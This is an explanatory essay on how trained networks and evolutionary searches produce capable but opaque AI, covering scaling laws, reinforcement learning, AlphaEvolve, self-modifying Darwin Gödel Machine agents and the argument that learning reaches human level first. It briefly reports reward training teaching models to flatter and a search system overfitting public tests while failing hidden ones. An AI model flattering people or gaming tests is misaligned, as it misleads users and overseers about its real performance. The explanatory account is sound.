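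People choose the network's architecture and its training text. The architecture is usually a transformer, in which the calculation at each position can draw on all the earlier positions. The training text for Chinchilla, a 2022 model from Google DeepMind, was 30% books and 4% computer code. But nobody specifies how the network should predict. To continue "17 × 24 =" correctly, it could store the answer or develop some way of multiplying, and the training objective is the same either way.

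The resulting model is good at continuing documents, but this does not make it helpful. Given a question, it may produce more questions, as on an exam paper. In the next stage, people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. A second network learns to predict their choices, and training adjusts the language model to produce answers that the second network scores highly. If raters tend to prefer flattering answers, this training may unintentionally teach the model to flatter.

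For some tasks a program can check the answer, so no rater is needed to score it. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained a model on mathematics problems with such scores. The model wrote 16 attempts at each problem, with up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning before each solution. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and four of the 16 attempts are correct. The average is 0.25, so the correct attempts are 0.75 above it and the others 0.25 below. Training makes the tokens in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse ones less likely. This method is called reinforcement learning. It has the weakness that Turing saw in rewards and punishments, because thousands of tokens share one score. The method works much better on a model that can already solve some of the problems.

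| Stage | People specify | Training determines |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting text | Architecture, text, loss | Which facts and methods the network stores, and how |
| Human ratings | Prompts, raters' instructions, scoring method | What makes an answer score well |
| Checkable tasks | Problems, checking program, number of attempts | Which strategies the model uses |

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, looked for such strategies by comparing answers to 240 questions from before and after training on mathematics, with 16 answers per question at each stage. They used a language model to describe the strategies so that they could be grouped. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the later answers used a strategy missing from the earlier answers to the same question. In one programming problem, all 16 earlier answers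 compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the later ones used a quicker search that no person had chosen. The original model may already have had this method but used it too rarely for it to appear in 16 answers. In their theory, the team treats training as a change in how often existing strategies appear.

### Scaling laws

Researchers can often forecast how low a network's loss will go, even though nobody can specify what it will learn. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls along a regular curve as parameters (weights and biases), data and computation grow. The fall is slow. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, and halving the loss takes about 10,000 times as many parameters. The regularity was valuable because researchers could use small, cheap models to predict the results of expensive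 ones.

Kaplan's team advised spending most of any extra computation on larger networks. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. They fitted this formula, in which `N` is the number of parameters and `D` the number of training tokens:

`L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β`

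`E` is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, since nobody can always guess the next word. The other two terms are the losses from having too small a network and too little data. Their published constants turned out to be wrong because the fitting program had stopped too early. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from the colours of dots in a published chart and fitted them again:

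`L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658`

This formula can be applied to Chinchilla and to Gopher, an earlier model with four times the parameters but much less training data. Training takes about `6ND` arithmetic operations, because each parameter needs roughly two operations per token in the forward pass and four in the backward pass.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
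| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Operations (`6ND`) | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Unavoidable loss | 1.8172 | 1.8172 |
| Loss from limited size | 0.0503 | 0.0815 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.1321 | 0.0752 |
| Predicted total | 1.9996 | 1.9739 |

Chinchilla used about as much computation as Gopher, but its avoidable loss is about 14% lower. Although their total losses differ only slightly, Chinchilla beat Gopher on a large range of tests. On one set of exam questions, it averaged 67.5%, over seven points higher than Gopher.

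If people split computation `C` optimally between parameters and data, the fitted exponents imply that avoidable loss is proportional to `C^(−0.178)`, so ten times the computation removes about a third of that loss. According to Our World in Data, the computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, avoidable loss would fall by roughly 23% a year by this formula, even if nobody improved the methods.

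### How the laws stand now

A scaling law describes one way of training and can't be used to predict when somebody will find a better one. Training methods have improved a great deal since 2022, so the constants from that year are mainly of historical interest. Patel and Han (2026) ran small-scale tests of recipes and data from 2019 to 2025. They found in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. OpenAI recently published the prediction loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) estimate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that this loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025.

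The regularity extends to very small models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found it in networks with only 4 million parameters, but they had to try many combinations of training settings at each size. No law was visible with 4 or 16 combinations, and an accurate one required 256. They still warn that small errors add up in extrapolations to large models.

Lower loss is also an imperfect guide to what a model can do. Lourie and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as 39% of tasks improved predictably. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, 2026) examines more than a hundred training runs and finds that the smooth loss curve is the sum of many separate events in which the network learns to predict a particular token in its context. The total loss can therefore be predictable even if nobody knows which token the network will learn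 to predict next.

Reinforcement learning has moved ability further away from prediction loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had roughly equal losses from the first stage of training but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which has scaling laws of its own. Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of problems solved, `R`:

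`R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)`

The share starts at `R₀` and levels off at a ceiling `A`. `C_mid` is the amount of computation needed to reach half the gain, and `B` sets how steep the climb is. A curve fitted to the first half of a run of 100,000 processor-hours closely predicted the second half. Different training methods had different ceilings, so a method that led early could fall behind later. Doing one calculation at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

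These laws are less dependable than the ones for text. Cheng and colleagues could predict mathematics scores at up to about twice the computation used in their fit, but their predictions for coding and planning were worse. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, found good laws in two video games, but only after replacing the average game score with a rating based on which player did better on each level. They doubt that every environment has such a law.

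Models can also use more computation when they answer. One method, described in *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), blocks the marker that ends a model's reasoning and adds the word "Wait", so that the model continues. This often improves accuracy, but *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports diminishing returns and finds that longer reasoning sometimes led models to abandon correct answers. Other methods run several attempts in parallel. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports better results from several agents working in parallel than from one agent thinking longer, with a similar wait for the user. The term "reasoning time" covers several procedures, and no single formula describes them all.

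### What exactly is opaque

The builders of a network know its objective and usually its training data. They can read every weight and repeat any calculation with the same result, but they lack a way to translate the weights into a statement of what the system has learned.

This is possible in very small networks. It is easy to see that A and B above mean "at least one" and "both". Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network with two hidden units to detect whether a row of six binary digits was symmetrical, and could explain the solution it learned. Weights on opposite sides of the middle were equal in size and opposite in sign, so the inputs from a symmetrical row cancelled out. The weights on each side were in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, so no other row could cancel.

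Their other example was harder to interpret. A network learned the relationships in two family trees, one English and one Italian, from 100 of the 104 facts, and got the other four right. It had six hidden units to represent 24 people, so no unit stood for a single person. A diagram of the weights showed that one unit separated the English from the Italians, another tracked generation, and a third tracked the branch of the family. The researchers had not supplied these categories, but they already knew the family trees and had shrunk unneeded weights during training to make the diagram easier to interpret.

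Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, which would take about 2,200 years to read aloud at one a second. The weights are also hard to interpret because a fact may depend on many of them, each of which may help with many other facts. Different weights can produce the same behaviour, so the task doesn't determine which solution training will find. Exclusive-or, for example, works equally well if one hidden unit detects "the first input only", the other detects "the second input only", and the output unit fires for either. A language model's written reasoning can offer clues, but the same weights produced it, and it may not describe how the model calculated the answer.

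Rosenblatt accepted this from the start. He held that information is stored in "connections or associations" rather than in a coded record. If memory were such a record, he wrote, someone who knew the code could recover what an organism remembered, much as one develops a photographic negative. In Cyc, a person who doubts that people love their children can look up that sentence and delete it. A trained network may give answers that depend on the same claim, but no single weight corresponds to the sentence.

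## The evolutionary route, varying and selecting

Backpropagation works only when a small change to a weight has a small effect on the error, which the computer can calculate. An evolutionary method needs only candidates that a computer can vary and a test that scores each one. It can therefore work on programs, circuits and other things that have no slope to calculate. As in the airport example, the computer starts with a population of candidates, usually random ones. It scores them, discards the worst and makes new ones from the survivors, repeating these steps until the scores are good enough or stop improving. Mutation is a random change to a candidate, and crossover joins part of one candidate to part of another.

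Selection spreads an improvement quickly. A variant that leaves twice as many copies as its rivals can grow from one in a thousand to about half the population in ten generations. Finding an improvement is harder, because most random changes to a working program break it or have no effect.

### Friedberg's machine code

In 1958 Richard Friedberg, at IBM, tried to get a computer to find its own programs in machine code, the numerical instructions that a processor carries out directly. He simulated a tiny computer called Herman, whose programs each had 64 instructions of 14 binary digits. Every combination of 14 binary digits was a valid instruction, so Herman could still run a program after any change to it. There were 2⁸⁹⁶ possible programs, about 5 × 10²⁶⁹.

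Friedberg's procedure kept one program rather than a population. For each of the program's 64 places it stored two alternative instructions, and it favoured the one that had been in use more often when the program succeeded. Occasionally it replaced an instruction with a random one. The tasks were simple, such as moving a binary digit from one place in memory to another. The procedure solved some of them, but it failed several hundred thousand times at one of the simplest before its first success. If a task combines two of these and the program gets no credit until both are right, the odds multiply, and the wait grows to something like a million hours of computing. Minsky pointed out in 1961 that the procedure had taken about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. An instruction could get credit for successes it had nothing to do with, so the records were often misleading.

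### McCarthy's objection

In 1959, McCarthy objected to trying out arbitrary behaviours, citing Friedberg's work and an approach of his own. He argued that interesting behaviours are rare and, more importantly, that a small change in an idea can require a complicated change in the code.

Suppose a program in machine code plans car journeys, and someone wants it to avoid toll roads. A person can say this in a few words, but the program may need thirty new instructions in several places, and any one of them may be useless or harmful without the others. A random mutation has almost no chance of adding all thirty at once. Selection can't accumulate them gradually either, because programs with only some of them score no better than the original.

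McCarthy's comparison with an animal built from blueprints was about this problem. He knew that real genes somehow avoid it. A single mutation may lengthen a leg, for example, and the bone, muscle and skin all grow to match. He found it hard to see how genes could be general enough to describe such different animals and still allow so many useful small changes. He then listed five features that a system should have if it is to evolve intelligence of human order:

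1. It can represent every behaviour, for instance by writing programs in a general-purpose language.
2. Interesting changes in behaviour are simple to express.
3. Everything except the most routine behaviour can be improved, including the mechanism that makes the improvements.
4. It has or evolves concepts of partial success, because clear successes are too rare on difficult problems.
5. It can create subroutines to use as units in larger procedures, and has some way of recognising which ones are likely to be useful.

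Friedberg's procedure gave no credit for partial success in a trial. McCarthy's own work concentrated on one of the five features, making interesting changes simple to express.

Other researchers kept using evolution but looked for better ways to represent programs. In genetic programming, which John Koza developed from the late 1980s, each program is a tree of operations. The tree for "distance ÷ speed + waiting time", for example, has "distance ÷ speed" as one of its branches. Koza's early programs were in Lisp, which McCarthy had invented, and later versions could also evolve subroutines. Crossover replaces a branch of one program with a branch of another, and the result always runs because every branch is a complete expression. This prevents the worst of the blueprint failures, in which no animal can grow at all, but a random branch from another program is still more likely to do harm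 than good.

### Hillis's sorting networks

Danny Hillis, who designed an early computer with tens of thousands of processors, used evolution to design sorting networks, a problem people had worked on for decades. A sorting network is a fixed list of comparisons that puts numbers in order. Each comparison checks the numbers in two positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. Three numbers can be sorted by comparing positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2 again. This turns 3, 2, 1 into 2, 3, 1, then 2, 1, 3, and finally 1, 2, 3.

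A shorter list makes a faster program or a cheaper circuit, and the shortest list is hard to find even for sixteen numbers. Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, gave the records that people had set:

| Network for 16 numbers | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Bose and Nelson, 1962 | 65 |
| Batcher; Floyd and Knuth, 1964 | 63 |
| Shapiro, 1969 | 62 |
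| Green, 1969 | 60 |
| Hillis, evolution with ordinary tests | 65 |
| Hillis, evolution with evolving tests | 61 |

Hillis ran populations of 65,536 sorting networks for up to 5,000 generations. Each network started with the same 32 comparisons as most of the best known networks, and the rest were random. The computer scored each network by the share of test sequences it sorted correctly, which gave credit for partial success. The worse half of the population left no offspring. Survivors mated with near neighbours on a grid, and about one site in a thousand mutated in each generation.

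These runs got stuck at 65 comparisons. One reasonably good network, or a few equally good ones, would take over the grid, and any further change made a network worse at first. The tests had also become so easy that nearly every network passed, so they no longer distinguished one network from another.

Hillis solved both problems by letting the tests evolve too. He added a second population, made up of sets of 10 to 20 test sequences. He scored each set by how many of its sequences the network at the same place on the grid failed to sort. When many networks shared a weakness, tests that exposed it multiplied, giving networks without the weakness an advantage. These runs kept improving for tens of thousands of generations, and the best network used 61 comparisons.

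That is one more than Green needed, and Hillis had borrowed about half the list from human designs. Even so, there are about 10⁵⁸ ways to choose another 28 comparisons, and his population could test at most 330 million networks in 5,000 generations. Evolution can clearly succeed even when good solutions are rare, if partly successful candidates score better and lie close to one another. Hillis's representation helped because every list of comparisons is a valid program, and changing one comparison usually affects only some of the results.

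In *Recreating evolution inside a computer*, a Web of Stories interview recorded in 2016, Hillis recalled that "I could see all the lines of code" in the evolved sorters but could not explain why their particular lists of comparisons worked. Their correctness was easy to check, because a network that sorts all 65,536 sequences of sixteen 0s and 1s will sort any sixteen values. He suspected that many systems have no explanation simple enough to tell. He compared the sorters to the roundworm *C. elegans*. Biologists know how all of its few hundred nerve cells connect but still can't explain how it works.

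The sorters were therefore opaque, even though they consisted entirely of explicit instructions that anyone could read.

### Thompson's circuit

Thompson, in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, evolved a circuit that is even harder to explain. He used a chip whose connections software can rewrite, and confined the circuit to a corner of 100 cells, whose settings took 1,800 bits. The circuit had to output 5 volts for one of two tones, at 1 and 10 kilohertz, and 0 volts for the other. A clock to time the waves would have made this easy, but Thompson provided none. Each cell reacts in a few billionths of a second, so the circuit had to tell apart waves up to a hundred thousand times longer than that.

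The population had 50 circuits, and none in the first generation could do the task. The computer loaded each circuit onto the real chip, played it ten half-second tones and measured how far its average output for one tone differed from its average for the other. Earlier experiments that registered only whether the output was above or below a threshold had failed, which supports McCarthy's point about partial success. With the finer score, the circuit worked almost perfectly by generation 3500, and the last faults disappeared around generation 4100. The run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks and about 250,000 trials, while the chip had some 10⁵⁴² possible settings.

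Thompson then froze the cells one after another and found that the circuit needed only 32 of them. Some of the 32 had no connected path to the output, yet freezing them made the circuit perform worse. He thought they probably affected their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic fields, which chip designers try to keep out of their calculations. The circuit also depended on the conditions in which it had evolved. It worked only over a range of about 10°C, and when Thompson moved the best circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another 100 generations restored it. An engineer who understood how the circuit kept time might have predicted these limits, but Thompson had to find them by experiment.

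### Evolution strategies

An evolution strategy is an evolutionary method for adjusting lists of numbers, such as the weights of a network. Instead of keeping the best candidates and discarding the rest, the usual modern version combines all of them into one update. It makes `N` copies of the network, adds random noise to the weights of each copy, scores the copies, and moves the original towards the noise that went with high scores:

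`new θ = θ + α · (1/N) · Σ Zₙεₙ`

`θ` stands for the weights, `εₙ` for the noise in copy `n`, and `α` for the step size. `Zₙ` is copy `n`'s score minus the average score, divided by the standard deviation.

Suppose a network has two weights, both 0.5, and we test it on ten problems. The program makes four copies of the network, multiplies random noise by 0.1, and adds it to each copy's weights. The noise normally follows a bell curve, but this example uses only 1 and −1 to keep the arithmetic simple.

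| Copy | Noise | Weights | Problems solved | `Z` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | 0.6, 0.6 | 6 | 0.45 |
| B | 1, −1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 8 | 1.34 |
| C | −1, 1 | 0.4, 0.6 | 2 | −1.34 |
| D | −1, −1 | 0.4, 0.4 | 4 | −0.45 |

Multiplying each copy's noise by its `Z` and averaging gives 0.89 for the first weight and −0.45 for the second. With a step size of 0.1, the weights become 0.589 and 0.455. The procedure determines which way each weight should move without calculating anything about how the network operates.

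Researchers long assumed that this would be hopeless for a network with billions of weights. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) tried it on language models that had already learned to predict text. The task, called Countdown, is to combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 100, 50, 6 and 3 make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Each update used only 30 copies, while earlier work on networks of a few million weights or fewer had used 10,000 or more. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

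| Model | Before training | Best reinforcement learning result | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Llama, 1 billion | 0.4 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 10.0 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

The setup gave reinforcement learning some advantage, because the team tuned its settings separately for each model but used the same settings for every evolutionary run. The evolution strategy also used less memory, since it needs no backward pass. But the comparison covered only one kind of arithmetic puzzle, and the models had already received most of their training through gradient descent. The result suggests that evolution is a serious way to adjust a large network, but it is little evidence about whether evolution could train one from random weights.

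### Language models that propose the changes

Mutation doesn't have to be random. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes language models as "mutation operators" that know something about the subject. The best-known system of this kind is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. A user supplies a starting program and a second program that scores candidates, and AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

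1. Choose a program from a database of earlier attempts, plus a few others for inspiration.
2. Put them in a prompt, with their scores and any instructions or background that the user has provided.
3. Have a language model write changes to the chosen program.
4. Run the changed program, score it and add it to the database.

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (square tables of numbers) with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. This was a record for methods that also work on larger matrices by treating them as blocks. For a single pair of 4 × 4 matrices of ordinary numbers, people already knew methods that needed fewer multiplications. At Google, AlphaEvolve improved the scheduling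 of data centres and sped up the training of the language models it used.

AlphaEvolve needed thousands of samples from a language model, while its predecessor, FunSearch, needed millions. Testing can still be computationally demanding, and Novikov and colleagues considered it feasible to spend around 100 hours of computing on a single candidate. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes saving computation by evolving a program that searches for solutions. Running the model takes a lot of computation, but each search program it writes can try many possibilities using little.

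The same approach can improve the system that does the improving. In the 2000s the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are almost never available in practice. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) dropped the proof and tested each change instead. This made the system practical to run but gave up the understanding that a proof would provide.

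The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with a coding agent, which is a language model plus ordinary code that gives it tools and instructions. In each round, a second language model reads records of an agent's failed attempts and writes an English description of one possible improvement. The agent then makes that change to its own code, producing a new agent. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins an archive of possible parents.

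The choice of parents favours agents with high scores and few offspring. An agent that solves a share `a` of the test problems and has `n` working offspring gets this weight:

`w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) · 1/(1 + n)`

An agent that solves 60% and has three offspring gets a weight of 0.18, while one that solves 50% and has none gets 0.5. The second is therefore almost three times as likely to become a parent. This weighting keeps the search from concentrating on whichever agent is currently ahead. The best agent's ancestors included two that scored worse than their own parents.

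After 80 rounds with a language model from 2024, the agent solved 50% of the problems on SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults, up from 20% at the start. A run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000. Versions without the archive, or without self-modification, cost about $10,000 each and did worse. A programmer could follow the changes. For example, the agent gained a tool for replacing part of a file instead of rewriting all of it, and began to make several attempts at a problem and pick the best. The changes also helped with a newer language model, which solved 19% of the problems with the original agent's code and 59.5% with the evolved code.

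Later systems changed how the search works. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent partly by how well its descendants do. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let an agent rewrite the procedure that decides what to improve, which the Darwin Gödel Machine had left fixed. This comes close to McCarthy's requirement that the improving mechanism should be improvable. Some agents added a permanent memory and a record of which changes had worked. Improvement procedures that evolved on paper review and robot reward design also helped to produce better graders of olympiad mathematics.

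The language model's weights and the tests stayed fixed, as did the rule for choosing parents in the main experiments. The Hyperagents team therefore said it had not shown that improvement would speed itself up.

### Whether this answers McCarthy

Language models make McCarthy's objection much weaker. If someone asks a model to make a journey planner avoid toll roads, it can write all thirty instructions together, so a conceptually small change becomes a single step in the search. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, one model describes a change in English and another carries it out. McCarthy wanted a program that people could improve by telling it things in sentences of logic, whereas here a model writes the sentences, and writes them in English.

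Useful changes also seem to be far less rare. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) collected 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve, with over 10,000 programs. They picked 36 points at which a run had reached a new best score and gave a language model the prompt from each point ten more times. In the typical case every new program ran, and the median score was 76% of the original's, although the program was almost never identical. An average prompt would probably do worse, since these had already led to a success once, but the results are still far better than Friedberg's hundreds of thousands of failures.

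But the ability to propose sensible changes came from gradient descent on text and code that people had written. The objection to random mutation still stands, and these systems avoid it by using knowledge from the neural route, so they depend on that knowledge being relevant. *Toward Self-Evolving Geospatial Algorithms* (2026) points out that users can steer AlphaEvolve's search only through the text in the prompt, so a user with a specialised problem may have to supply the expertise.

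Much of what such systems do is more mundane than inventing algorithms. Pelleriti and colleagues used a language model to sort every change into one of nine types, and checked a sample against human judgments. The most common type was adjusting numerical settings. Using an outside software library, making the program more efficient, and changing its basic structure were the changes most likely to raise a score, but they were rarer. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier.

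In the mathematical tasks, the team also took programs from the middle of a run and tuned their numerical settings by a standard method, with only 24 trials each. In 13 of 15 cases, this matched or beat the best program of the entire run. On one geometry problem, 100 rounds of evolution reached a score of 0.521, while tuning an earlier program reached 0.886. So the early rounds may find a good structure, while much of the later work is an inefficient way to adjust numbers.

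High scores can also mislead. On one programming contest problem, a system improved its score on the public tests but lost 1,610 rating points on the hidden ones. Selection favors whatever the test measures, so a person still has to judge whether the test measures the right thing.

### Gradient descent and natural selection

Hillis put simulated evolution in the same family as gradient descent because both use results from one region of possible solutions to guide where they search next. Natural selection also works this way, but it makes each adjustment differently from gradient descent.

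| | Gradient descent | Natural selection |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | One set of weights | A population |
| Where changes come from | A calculation of the slope for every weight | Random mutation and the mixing of parents' genes |
| What guides them | The measured error | Differences in survival and reproduction |
| What it requires | An error that varies smoothly with the weights | Inherited variation that affects reproduction |
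| Goal | The builders choose it | None, and what succeeds depends on the surroundings and competitors |

The main practical difference is how much information each trial provides. A backward pass finds a slope for each of a billion weights, while a score is a single number. An evolution strategy falls between the two, because averaging over noisy copies gives a rough estimate of the slope, which improves with more copies. With 30 copies and a billion weights, the estimate is so rough that the update points almost at right angles to the steepest direction, which makes the method's strong results on Countdown surprising. Perhaps a model already trained on text has many useful settings close to its current one, so even a poor estimate of the direction is enough.

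The comparison with biology is also loose because animals improve in two ways. Hannun (2021), in *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, distinguishes learning within a lifetime from the evolution that made such learning possible. Evolution took nearly four billion years, roughly a billion times longer than the few years a child takes to learn. Training a network from random weights has to do some of both jobs. A single network improves with experience, as a child does, but a child is born with a brain that evolution has already shaped.

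The human genome has about three billion letters and the brain has something like a hundred trillion connections, so the genome must contain rules for growing a brain rather than a list of its parts. This partly answers McCarthy's puzzle, since changing one rule can change many parts together. Hannun argues that methods that spell out every part of a candidate will scale poorly for the same reason. In Web of Stories' *How to create an intelligence*, Hillis similarly suggested evolving something that builds a program, which then learns for itself. The problems would start with a box that has one switch and one light, and gradually become as complicated as giving medicine to a human body.

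Hannun reported that evolutionary algorithms had brought only limited improvements to machine learning by 2021. But he thought a kind of evolution was already happening in the research literature, where researchers vary network designs and keep the ones that score well. They typically don't know why one design is more accurate than another.

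## The argument that learning reaches human level first

On the logic route, somebody has to work out how an ability is possible before a machine can have it. Evolution produced people without meeting that requirement. Several writers have built on this fact, and their claims combine into an argument that learning will win the race:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence although nobody understood how to make it.
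2. A search that people design can do at least as well as evolution.
3. The computation that a search needs keeps getting cheaper, while people don't get much faster at analysing intelligence.
4. A search will therefore reach human level before analysis does.

"Search" here means any process that tries possibilities and moves towards the ones that score well, so it includes training by gradient descent.

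The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the first claim its best-known name, "competence without comprehension". In his 2012 Atlantic essay, *A Perfect and Beautiful Machine*, he found the same idea in Darwin and Turing. Natural selection produces efficient organisms without grasping what it is doing, and a computer can do perfect arithmetic without knowing what arithmetic is. In a talk for Big Think, Dennett said that people have the order backwards when they send their children to university to acquire comprehension and expect competence to follow. He thinks comprehension results from having many competences. Dennett was discussing what the process or the machine comprehends, but the idea extends to its makers. If a process with no comprehension could produce minds, engineers may not need to understand minds to build one.

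In *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior; or, The Songs of Eden*, Danny Hillis (1988) called it "a seductive idea" that a big enough network of simple parts might start to think, since nobody would have to understand intelligence first. Hillis, who later evolved sorting networks he could not explain, was still wary of the idea, which doesn't tell anyone what to build. He thought that a little understanding could help a lot, and gave the example of whirlpools. Physicists can simulate them with imaginary particles that all move at the same speed on a hexagonal grid and collide like billiard balls. Real molecules behave quite differently, but the whirlpools still look right because the particles obey a few simple laws, such as the conservation of energy. The physicists could do this without a theory of whirlpools, but they had to know which facts about fluids mattered.

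By the 1990s Hillis had more or less given up on designing intelligence piece by piece. In *Close To The Singularity*, Hillis (1996) wrote that engineers could in principle build every piece, but that it would take "three hundred years". Tens of thousands of people would have to divide the mind into a vision box, a grammar box and so on, and agree on how the boxes should connect. He doubted that the brain was so neatly divided, and he wanted a thinking machine in his own lifetime, so he turned to evolution.

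### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, supplied the historical case for the third claim in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Looking back over 70 years of AI, he found that researchers kept building their own knowledge into their programs. This always helped at first and satisfied the researchers, but progress then levelled off, and a general method that could use much more computation overtook those programs.

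| Field | Knowledge that researchers built in | What overtook it |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | The special structure of the game | Massive search, which beat the world champion in 1997 |
| Go | Human knowledge of the game, to reduce the need for search | Search combined with learning from self-play, about 20 years later |
| Speech recognition | Words, speech sounds and the vocal tract | Statistical models, then deep learning |
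| Vision | Edges, cylinders and hand-designed features | Deep learning |

Sutton thought researchers made this mistake because they planned as if they would always have the same amount of computation, which would make adding knowledge one of the few ways to improve a program. But computation gets much cheaper over time, so the method that works best after slightly longer than a typical project is usually one that can use much more of it. He concluded that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and that people should build in only the methods for discovering them.

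Sutton separates methods that gain from cheaper computation from those that don't, which doesn't quite match the division between learning and logic. People wrote the chess program of 1997 with little use of learning, and it won because faster hardware let it search more positions. A general theorem prover is also a general method, so by Sutton's reasoning it should have gained from cheaper computation too. It didn't, and Cyc's experience suggests why. The number of possible deductions grows so quickly that a computer a thousand times faster gets only a few steps further. The Cyc team switched off the general prover and wrote over a thousand special-purpose reasoners, the kind of work Sutton expected to help early and then stall.

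### Our existence is weak evidence

The second claim assumes that human-level intelligence isn't extraordinarily hard for a search to find. Evolution found it, but *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) points out that this evidence is subject to an observation selection effect. Anyone who wonders how often intelligence evolves will live on a planet where it did, whether that happens on nearly every planet with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. We therefore can't tell from our existence alone which is true.

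Other animals provide better evidence, because our own ancestors were bound to have whatever evolution needed to produce us, but octopuses weren't. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless have good memories and use tools. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, use tools too. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Biologists call this convergent evolution, meaning that separate lines evolved the same ability independently.

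A simple case shows how strong this evidence is. If you think it equally likely that an ability evolves on 1% or on 100% of planets like ours, and you then find it in an animal outside our own line, the second possibility becomes a hundred times as likely as the first. So the evolution from simple nerves to tool use was probably not a rare accident.

The octopus evidence could still mislead us. An octopus's brain may use methods that can't be extended to human level, just as a chess program's can't. The common ancestor of octopuses and humans already had nerve cells, so convergence can't show that nerve cells were easy to evolve. And no other animal has reached human level. This last point is less worrying, because the first species to get there may prevent others from following, and people have driven many species to extinction.

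Timing provides separate evidence. Suppose evolution had to complete `n` steps in order, each so unlikely that it would normally take longer than the Earth stays habitable. The chance of completing them all within time `t` is then proportional to `t^n`. It took about 4.5 billion years for people to appear on Earth, and the planet may stay habitable for another 1.1 billion. Of the planets where all the steps happen in time, the share that finish as early as ours did is:

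`(4.5/5.6)^n`

For seven steps this is about a fifth, and for twenty it is about 1%. So we probably didn't need dozens of very lucky steps, though we may have needed one or two, however unlikely. If one of them was the formation of the first living cell, it doesn't matter for AI, because a programmer can skip it.

The physicist Brandon Carter used similar timing to argue that intelligence is rare. He saw no reason why intelligence should typically take about as long to evolve as a star lasts. If it typically took much less time, we should have appeared much earlier. So it probably takes much longer, and on most planets the star dies before intelligence evolves.

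How much weight all this deserves depends on an unsettled question about probability. If a coin toss decided whether ten people or a thousand existed, then under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence would make a thousand people a hundred times as likely as ten. The same reasoning applied to planets overwhelmingly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, almost regardless of the fossils, which is a good reason to be suspicious of the reasoning. Under the rival Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of all observers who exist, so your existence alone proves little and the biological details matter. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that those details give the second claim perhaps moderate support. The claim also depends less on biology than it did in 2012, because trained networks now provide direct evidence of what a search can find.

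### The price of repeating evolution

Even if evolution wasn't especially lucky, it had an enormous number of attempts. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation all nervous systems had done over the history of evolution. Animals with nerve cells have existed for about 10¹⁶ seconds. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ of these animals were alive at any time, and that most were as small as nematode worms, with nervous systems that did about 10⁴ operations a second. Multiplying the three numbers gives about 10⁴¹ operations.

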